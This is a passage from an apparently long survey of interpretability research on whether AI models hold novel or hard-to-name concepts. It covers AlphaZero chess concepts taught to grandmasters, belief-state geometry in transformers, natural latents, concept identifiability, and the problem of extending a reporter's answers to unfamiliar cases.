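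The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called some of the ideas "something new" and others "not natural", and found some hard to spot even after seeing the solution. But in the preprint, Schut and colleagues also quote a player who thought one move, though strong, was still within a human perspective.

### What the players may have learned

Two of the published puzzles belong to the same concept. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This draws Black's pawn to h6, which weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6. White is better after this trade if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

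In the other puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first. On this concept, the player solved 0 of 4 puzzles before the lesson and 2 of 4 after it.

Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses, sacrificing pieces for a long-term advantage and improving the placement of their pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, the grandmaster was surprised by how AlphaZero combined these ideas and where it applied them. They describe the concept roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but concede that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

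The players may therefore have improved without learning a new concept. They may have got better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, or learned that some familiar ideas work in positions where they would normally reject them. The published examples fit the second explanation best. The researchers would still consider that a success, because they count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge.

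To distinguish these explanations, researchers could include puzzles where the natural move is the best one, because players who had only learned to distrust natural moves would get more of those wrong. They could also ask players to pick out new positions that share a concept with the ones they studied. Players who had grasped the concept should be able to do this even without a name for it.

A method that extracts one direction at a time may also miss what is most unusual about AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues observe that it puts less weight on the value of pieces than people do, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If these tendencies affect its play in most positions, they are closer to diasystemic novelty, meaning many coordinated shifts across a mind. A player could learn several of AlphaZero's manoeuvres from examples without adopting the way of playing that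 produced them.

Even so, this study is a bigger problem for Benson-Tilsen's argument than the earlier cases are. The directions the researchers found led to positions that some of the world's best players misjudged, even though the researchers had not chosen the concepts in advance or labeled examples of them.

### Missing labels in biology

It is harder to establish that a concept is new in biology than in chess, because the record of what people know is less complete. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and compared the features with a database of known protein properties, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Many features matched an entry in the database, but others matched none, even though they responded consistently to some pattern.

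A feature without a match in the database may still represent a familiar concept. Suppose a feature is active on 100 proteins that all have a certain kind of binding site, but biologists have recorded the site in only 20 of them. The feature would appear to be wrong 80% of the time when checked against the database. It would look like a poor detector of the site, or perhaps a detector of something unknown, even though it is right every time. Simon and Zou proposed using features to fill in missing database entries.

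The database may also lack a category for something specialists know well, and a feature may be an arbitrary mixture produced by the autoencoder. Even a real pattern that nobody has described may be only a new example of a familiar kind, such as another type of binding site. Benson-Tilsen would call this endosystemic novelty, because it fits alongside what biologists already know.

Laboratory experiments can settle some of these questions. If biologists change the part of a protein where a feature is active and the protein stops working, the pattern the feature responds to probably matters. This result would rule out many artefacts of the autoencoder, but it wouldn't show that biologists need a new concept to understand the pattern.

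Pierucci and colleagues describe the Principal Odor Map, a model of smell that researchers have checked against animal data. It assigns each molecule a position in a learned space that preserves similarities between smells. It also predicts receptor, neural and behavioural responses in distantly related species. These predictions could easily have failed, so their success is better evidence that the model has captured something real than a plausible label would be. Researchers can use the map even if its dimensions have no names, but a dimension can be useful without corresponding to a concept.

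The model Dolph2Vec learns from unlabeled recordings of dolphins. It recovers the known categories of signature whistles, which identify individual dolphins, along with finer acoustic structure. Recovering the known categories suggests that the method can find real units. Researchers could test whether the finer distinctions matter to dolphins by playing them sounds that differ only in those ways and checking whether they respond differently.

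### Whether people can understand every concept a model uses

The grandmasters studied only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. Researchers disagree about whether models also use important concepts that people could never learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, which seeks causal explanations of what happens inside networks, can succeed only if this is true.

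Other parts of their account give the conjecture some support. Networks generalise by learning regularities in their training data, which come from regularities in the world. An explanation also uses regularities, to replace many observations with a shorter description from which one can recover them. A network that generalises therefore contains something to explain. But people can't always understand a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file doesn't generally make its contents easier to understand.

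They also argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts the audience already has. A grandmaster may need only four positions to learn a concept that a beginner could not learn from four hundred. Schut and colleagues chose top players for this reason, hoping that AlphaZero's concepts would be just beyond what the players already knew.

Explanatory optimism could mean that people can understand a network with the concepts they have now, or that they can understand it after learning new ones, even if that takes years. The first claim is much stronger, while the second is more plausible but harder to refute, because someone can always blame a failure on a lack of time or a poor teacher. The grandmasters had limited time, for example, and Schut and colleagues think that more could have led to deeper insights.

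Pierucci and colleagues take seriously the possibility of alien concepts, meaning concepts with no adequate human counterpart. They distinguish these from ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them, and from new combinations of familiar concepts. A mermaid, for example, is not an alien concept, because anyone who knows about humans and fish can understand one. By this standard, the published chess examples are not alien either, because they combine familiar ideas and the grandmasters could follow and appreciate the resulting plans.

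Pierucci and colleagues describe a more alien, hypothetical feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes the meaning of a law and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might label it "violated expectation", but the model might be using a more precise distinction for which people have no concept.

In other cited work, agents learned to communicate while solving a shared task and achieved near-perfect results with signals that people found hard to interpret. A representation can therefore be useful without being easy to understand, though this doesn't show that people could never understand it.

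Interpretability's successes so far are weak evidence for optimism because most methods are biased toward concepts that people can already label. The chess study avoids part of this bias because nobody labelled the concepts, but its teachability filter has a similar effect.

### Using a concept that nobody can state

Researchers may be able to identify a representation and map which other representations are close to it even if nobody can interpret it. Pierucci and colleagues would consider a structure a candidate for an alien concept if researchers can find it again in different contexts, interventions on it have specific effects, and descriptions of it remain poor or inconsistent.

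They recommend comparing each intervention with a change of the same size in a random direction, and testing its effects on data that wasn't used to find the structure. These checks are needed because anyone who searches through thousands of features and behaviours will find a few striking pairs by chance.

The chess study shows that parts of this approach can work. Schut and colleagues used directions to find new positions and improve a student network's play, even though they could not fully describe those directions. They also mapped how each new concept relates to familiar ones. For example, the concept in the bishop and queen puzzles was positively linked to recapturing pieces and to "space", the area a player controls. These links give some idea of what the concept involves, although many different plans gain space or recapture pieces.

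However, success in teaching doesn't meet the requirement for interventions. It shows that the chosen positions contain useful lessons, but AlphaZero could have found its moves there without using the direction the researchers used to select the positions.

The grandmasters' results are a better reply to Benson-Tilsen's point that someone can predict a calculator's behaviour without understanding addition. A player who finds the right moves in new positions can apply the idea, even without being able to say what connects the positions. But such a player may not know when the idea will fail. Researchers monitoring a system could have the same problem with an unnamed concept. They might know that it usually precedes a certain action but be unable to predict the concept's effect in a new situation.

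Researchers could test both views further by looking for concepts that student networks learn easily but skilled people cannot, even after long study with different teachers. Repeated failures would count against explanatory optimism, though they would not prove that the concepts are beyond everyone. Five of the thirteen chess concepts partly fit this description, since a network learned them and the player who studied them did not improve. But each result comes from one player and about four puzzles per test, so chance could easily explain it. Researchers could teach the same five concepts to several more players, with more puzzles and more time, to find out whether any of them is unusually hard for people to learn.

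## Mathematical theories of what a model should represent

Schut and colleagues had to filter hundreds of candidate directions in AlphaZero because they had no theory of which ones to expect. Other researchers use theory to work out what any good predictor of some data would have to represent, then check whether a trained network represents it. They don't have to recognise a concept in the network first, but they must know or assume something about the process that produces the data.

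### Tracking what nobody can observe

Suppose the weather alternates between wet and dry spells. It rains on 80% of days in a wet spell and 20% of days in a dry one, and each night the spell has a 10% chance of changing. A forecaster can see whether it rains but not which spell it is. Mathematicians call such a process a *hidden Markov model*. The probabilities the forecaster assigns to the hidden states, here wet and dry, are the forecaster's *belief state*.

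At first, the forecaster gives each kind of spell a probability of 0.5. If it rains on the first day, the forecaster updates the belief state in two steps:

1. Rain is more likely in a wet spell, so the probability that the first day belonged to one is (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
2. The spell may have changed overnight, so the probability of a wet spell on the second day is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

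The chance of rain on the second day is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 64%.

One formula covers both steps for any number of hidden states:

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

Here η is the list of current probabilities. The entry of T in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* produces the latest observation and moves to state *j*. For rain, the rows of T are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by T gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26).

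If the first day is rainy and the second is dry, the probability of a wet spell falls to 0.43. It would be 0.57 if the dry day had come first, so the number of rainy days alone does not determine the probability.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. Each possible observation moves every point in the triangle into a smaller area, and the next observation does the same. For some processes, the points that a predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

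In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated such a fractal for a process with three hidden states and three symbols. They then trained a small transformer to predict the symbols and fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its final layer to the correct belief states. The mapped activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map had not produced the fractal by itself.

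However, the belief state has a look-alike in this experiment. If b is the probability of a wet spell, the chance of rain is 0.2 + 0.6b, so a linear probe that can read one can also read the other. The same is true of the fractal process, where the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities would have passed the test.

Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then their XOR. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third bit requires remembering the first, so the theory requires the network to represent the two possible first bits differently. They found that it did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol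 probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, so a monitor that read only one layer would have missed part of it.

This may explain why Othello networks represent the board. The board determines which moves can follow, so it serves as the belief state for a network that predicts moves. By the same reasoning, an optimal network would distinguish two boards that allow the same next moves if they can lead to different moves later. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on a new task often confused such boards, which suggests that real networks may only approximate what the theory predicts.

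The theory also doesn't require a model to represent belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the XOR process perfectly without doing so. Trained networks do represent belief states linearly, but this is an empirical finding.

The main limitation for ontology identification is that a predictor needs only the distinctions that affect its future observations. If a real diamond and a fake would look the same in every future video, an optimal predictor of the video does not need to distinguish them. In addition, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. The theory selects a minimal description of what matters for prediction, but the states in that description need not correspond to human concepts.

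### Belief states in language models

Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and trained each network on the process they were testing. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead used six open language models, already trained on ordinary data, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off.

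Linear probes recovered the correct belief states from the last 5,000 positions with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the belief states were shuffled, R² was extremely low. For two of the four families of processes, the probes also did better than is possible from the next-letter probabilities alone.

The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. At the last ten positions, they replaced the current belief state in the activations with one from a different sequence. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's prediction moved close to the one the new belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

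These interventions are less informative about look-alikes than the probes are. Changing a belief state usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, and that change could explain the new prediction. Balcells and colleagues also altered belief information without changing the next-letter probabilities and detected the alteration in later layers, but they have not established whether it affects predictions further ahead. The probe results also call for caution. Probes recovered surprisingly accurate belief states even from sequences that preserved only short-range patterns, so part of the high R² may come from recent letters, and the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well.

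*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports an experiment with more realistic data than letters from an artificial process. A hidden variable with eight possible states influenced a model's training text. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the beliefs an optimal observer would have had. Control models could also partly predict the current state, so predicting it correctly is weaker evidence than matching the observer's full set of probabilities.

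In these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden states because they had created them. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers have to infer them from the model's activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that groups SAE features and looks for groups whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The corners would be candidate hidden states, which could include states that people have no name for. But features can also produce this shape when each one covers a different range of a single variable, without any uncertainty between states. Prediction and intervention tests both supported the belief-state interpretation for only one group.

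So far, researchers have checked the theory in language models mainly on processes they already understood. The theory could help with novel concepts if searches like this one succeed more often. It is less useful for finding conceptual Doppelgängers, because an optimal predictor must contain certain information but may contain it twice.

### Concepts that any good predictor must contain

Two agents can make the same predictions with different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They treat a concept as a *latent*, a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly.

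Suppose Alice knows that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and considers both equally likely. Someone flips the coin ten times, and then ten times more. Alice's latent is the coin's bias. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* The parts of the data are independent given the latent. Once Alice knows the bias, the first ten flips reveal nothing more about the next ten.
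- *Redundancy.* Each part alone is enough to recover the latent. Either batch of ten flips will usually reveal the bias.

The second condition holds only approximately. Alice starts with one bit of uncertainty about the bias. Ten flips reduce this to about 0.07 bits on average, but a single flip leaves about 0.72. So the bias is close to a natural latent when the parts are batches of flips, but not when they are single flips. Temperature is similar, because any sizeable region of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and the detailed states of distant regions are roughly independent once it is known.

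Suppose Bob makes the same predictions about both batches but uses different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latents also make the batches independent, they determine Alice's natural latent. Bob's latents must contain all the information the two batches share, which includes the bias because each batch reveals it. Bob may have no single variable for the bias, but someone who knew all his latents could work it out.

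They also prove that Alice can have this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use an exact record of the first batch as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because anyone who already knows the first batch learns nothing more about it from the second. Alice's latent is then translatable only if the first batch determines it. Bob could also use a record of the second batch, so the second batch must determine Alice's latent too.

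The guarantee degrades gradually when the conditions are only approximately true:

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med measures how far Bob's latents are from making the parts independent, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one part. If Bob's latents satisfy mediation exactly, the bound for two batches of ten flips is 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's own example uses a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The latent is whether most flips in a batch were heads. Seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

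For Doppelgängers, this result means that if a model has two natural latents for the same parts, each determines the other, so they contain the same information. But the theorem doesn't show where either latent is in the model or that the model connects them. It also doesn't apply to someone with separate concepts of the morning star and the evening star, because the two concepts explain different observations.

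The theorem is less useful for novel concepts, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the chosen parts. If an AI has a natural latent, and people predict those parts equally well using concepts that fully explain how the parts are related, then the people's concepts already contain the AI's latent, even if nobody has named it. The theorem doesn't cover a concept that lets a model predict something better than people can, as some of AlphaZero's may.

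A discovery can also change an agent's predictions. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an old concept can still carry over if it is natural for observations that the old theory predicted correctly. For example, the concept of a diamond might survive the discovery of nuclei.

### When two agents predict almost alike

A person and an AI will rarely make exactly the same predictions, and even if their predictions are nearly the same, their natural latents may not be. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which someone sends a message of a million random bits through a channel. One agent is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

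The two agents' predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small for a system of this size. For the first agent, the whole message is a natural latent, because both ends of the channel contain it. For the second, the natural latent is empty, because the two ends have nothing in common. The two latents differ by a million bits, even though each meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

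The post suggests some ways around this, such as measuring the difference between agents in another way. It also proves that latents stay comparable if both agents construct them by a particular procedure, although this guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows.

Several commenters doubted that the example matters much in practice. The two agents have radically different views of the channel, and a person and a language model are unlikely to differ in this way just because they learned from different data. A realistic agent might also keep the two views as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent. Another commenter thought such large changes might be desirable, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject.

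Wentworth and Lorell support their theory with proofs and examples, not experiments on networks. To apply it to a large model, researchers would have to choose the parts of the data, compare the model's predictions with people's, and check that each part reveals the concept. If the predictions differed slightly, researchers would also need a reason to think the difference was harmless.

### Whether activations determine their concepts

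Researchers who use SAEs start from activations instead of predictions, and get different lists of features from different random seeds. This may be because training stops before it finds the best list, or because the activations do not determine a unique list. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe the concepts as hidden causes of the activations. A complete explanation specifies how common each concept is and which activations it produces. They give an example that fits a neuron that is on half the time:

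| Explanation | Concept | How often it occurs | Chance that the neuron is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | c | 50% | 0 |
| First | d | 50% | 1 |
| Second | a | 75% | 1/3 |
| Second | b | 25% | 1 |

In the second explanation, the neuron is on in 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 50% of cases, the same as in the first. But when the neuron is on, concept d is certainly present under the first explanation, while a and b are equally likely under the second. Observing this neuron for longer would never show which explanation is right.

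Squires and Ravikumar prove that, under certain conditions, the concepts of two explanations that fit equally well differ only by a one-to-one relabelling. In both explanations, different concept values must always produce different signals, and the same kind of noise must then turn those signals into activations. The proof also requires some further technical conditions.

Even a one-to-one relabelling can hide the concepts people want. In Leask and colleagues' imagined network with three colours and three shapes, someone could number the nine combinations from 1 to 9 in any order. The numbers would preserve all the information, but "red" might correspond to 2, 5 and 9.

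Stronger assumptions about the concepts rule out more relabellings, but some common assumptions are not strong enough. Suppose two activations equal two independent concepts, c₁ and c₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, so they explain the activations equally well. Independent component analysis, an older method that Squires and Ravikumar's framework covers, avoids this problem by assuming the concepts are not normally distributed.

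Comparing different classes of data can also narrow the possibilities. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) give the example of shark and turtle images. The sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". They prove that, under their assumptions, comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the three shark concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but not from each other, because both occur only with sharks. Adding images of octopuses, which are predators without sleek bodies, would separate "sleek body" from "predator".

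With enough variety among the classes, researchers could recover every concept that depends on the class, up to a *permutation* and an *element-wise transformation*. The permutation means that the concepts may come in any order, and the element-wise transformation means that each may be on a different scale, such as Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. These ambiguities are much less harmful than the arbitrary numbering of colours and shapes, because each recovered variable still corresponds to one concept.

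The proof requires class labels but not concept labels, so it could in principle cover concepts that people have no name for. It also makes the substantial assumptions that the observations preserve all the information in the concepts and that the concepts are independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues suggest that independence is natural for "wings" and "feathers" once we know that an animal is a bird. It would fail for size and feather colour if larger birds in the data tended to have darker feathers.

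Zheng and colleagues tested their results on synthetic data and five real-world datasets. Their theorem is about the concepts that generate data such as images of animals. Researchers could treat a network's activations as the data, but they would have to show that the activations meet the theorem's assumptions. That is hard in a large language model, because checking whether its concepts are independent seems to require knowing what they are.

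These theorems are most useful for look-alikes, because they specify how the data must vary before two concepts can be told apart. They are less useful for Doppelgängers, because if a network contains two copies of a concept that always have the same value, an explanation with one concept fits the activations just as well as one with two.

### Extending a concept to unfamiliar situations

Even if researchers recover a concept correctly in familiar situations, they still have to decide how it applies elsewhere. Two researchers who responded to ARC's report argued that a method can't do this safely without information about human values. They considered a method that receives a predictor and correct answers to a yes-or-no question for a limited set of easy cases. The method produces a reporter that has to meet two requirements:

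- *Safety.* The reporter never answers "yes" when the right answer is "no".
- *Generalisation.* The reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

If such a method existed, its users could add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. The larger set would still contain no mistakes, so the method would have to produce another new answer. By repeating this, they could apparently extend the labels from a few examples to every possible case.

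The researchers found this result unreasonable because some of those cases depend on what people value. A surgical robot might turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the last molecule. The dog's organs would all look normal, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. A system might learn from examples that moving or rotating an object makes no difference, but to know that mirroring matters for the dog and not for the diamond, it would have to know something about why people care about each. The answers in the easy set concern only plain facts, so it is unclear where the system would get that knowledge.

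A system could instead stop extending the concept when a case is too unfamiliar. The researchers replied that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of human values. They acknowledged that they had not proved the task impossible. Commenters raised several objections.

One objection was that repetition can't add information. If the original examples don't determine the answer to a hard case, running the method again won't help. The researchers agreed that repetition seemed absurd, and said this was why they doubted that such a method could exist. But they didn't think the objection settled how much the original examples determine, because the repeated steps might only be a slow way to work out what those examples already imply.

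Another commenter pointed out that endless progress need not cover every case. Suppose a classifier can judge only short essays, and each improvement lets it remove one more blank space from the end of an essay before judging it. Each improvement adds essays that it couldn't judge before, namely short ones followed by more blank spaces. But no number of improvements lets it judge a long essay with no blank spaces at the end. A method could therefore meet both requirements forever without reaching any case that depends on values.

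The safety requirement may also be unrealistic. If each round has an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of 100 rounds without a mistake is about 37%. The researchers suggested combining several reporters that use different sensors, but a commenter replied that the reporters' mistakes might not be independent.

The objection that matters most for ARC's problem is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. ARC asks only about cases with a clear answer, even if people can't find it. If a thief has secretly replaced the diamond with a fake, the diamond is gone, regardless of anyone's view about values. If someone has ground the diamond to dust, the reporter could answer that the case is ambiguous, and a planner could avoid plans that lead to such cases. The argument is therefore stronger for questions like whether carbon-14 counts as carbon than for hidden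 theft.

Ambiguous cases remain difficult to recognise. One commenter suggested that, if some concepts are more natural than others, a system could notice when properties that had always occurred together no longer did. The redundancy condition for natural latents suggests a way to do this. In ordinary dogs, the state of the organs and the ability to digest food both indicate whether the dog is healthy. In the mirror-image dog these indicators conflict, which would be a warning that "healthy" no longer applies in the usual way. The parts of a mirror-image diamond would still be consistent with each other. But the warning for the dog would appear only if someone had included digestion among the parts, and people would probably choose the parts according to what they care about.
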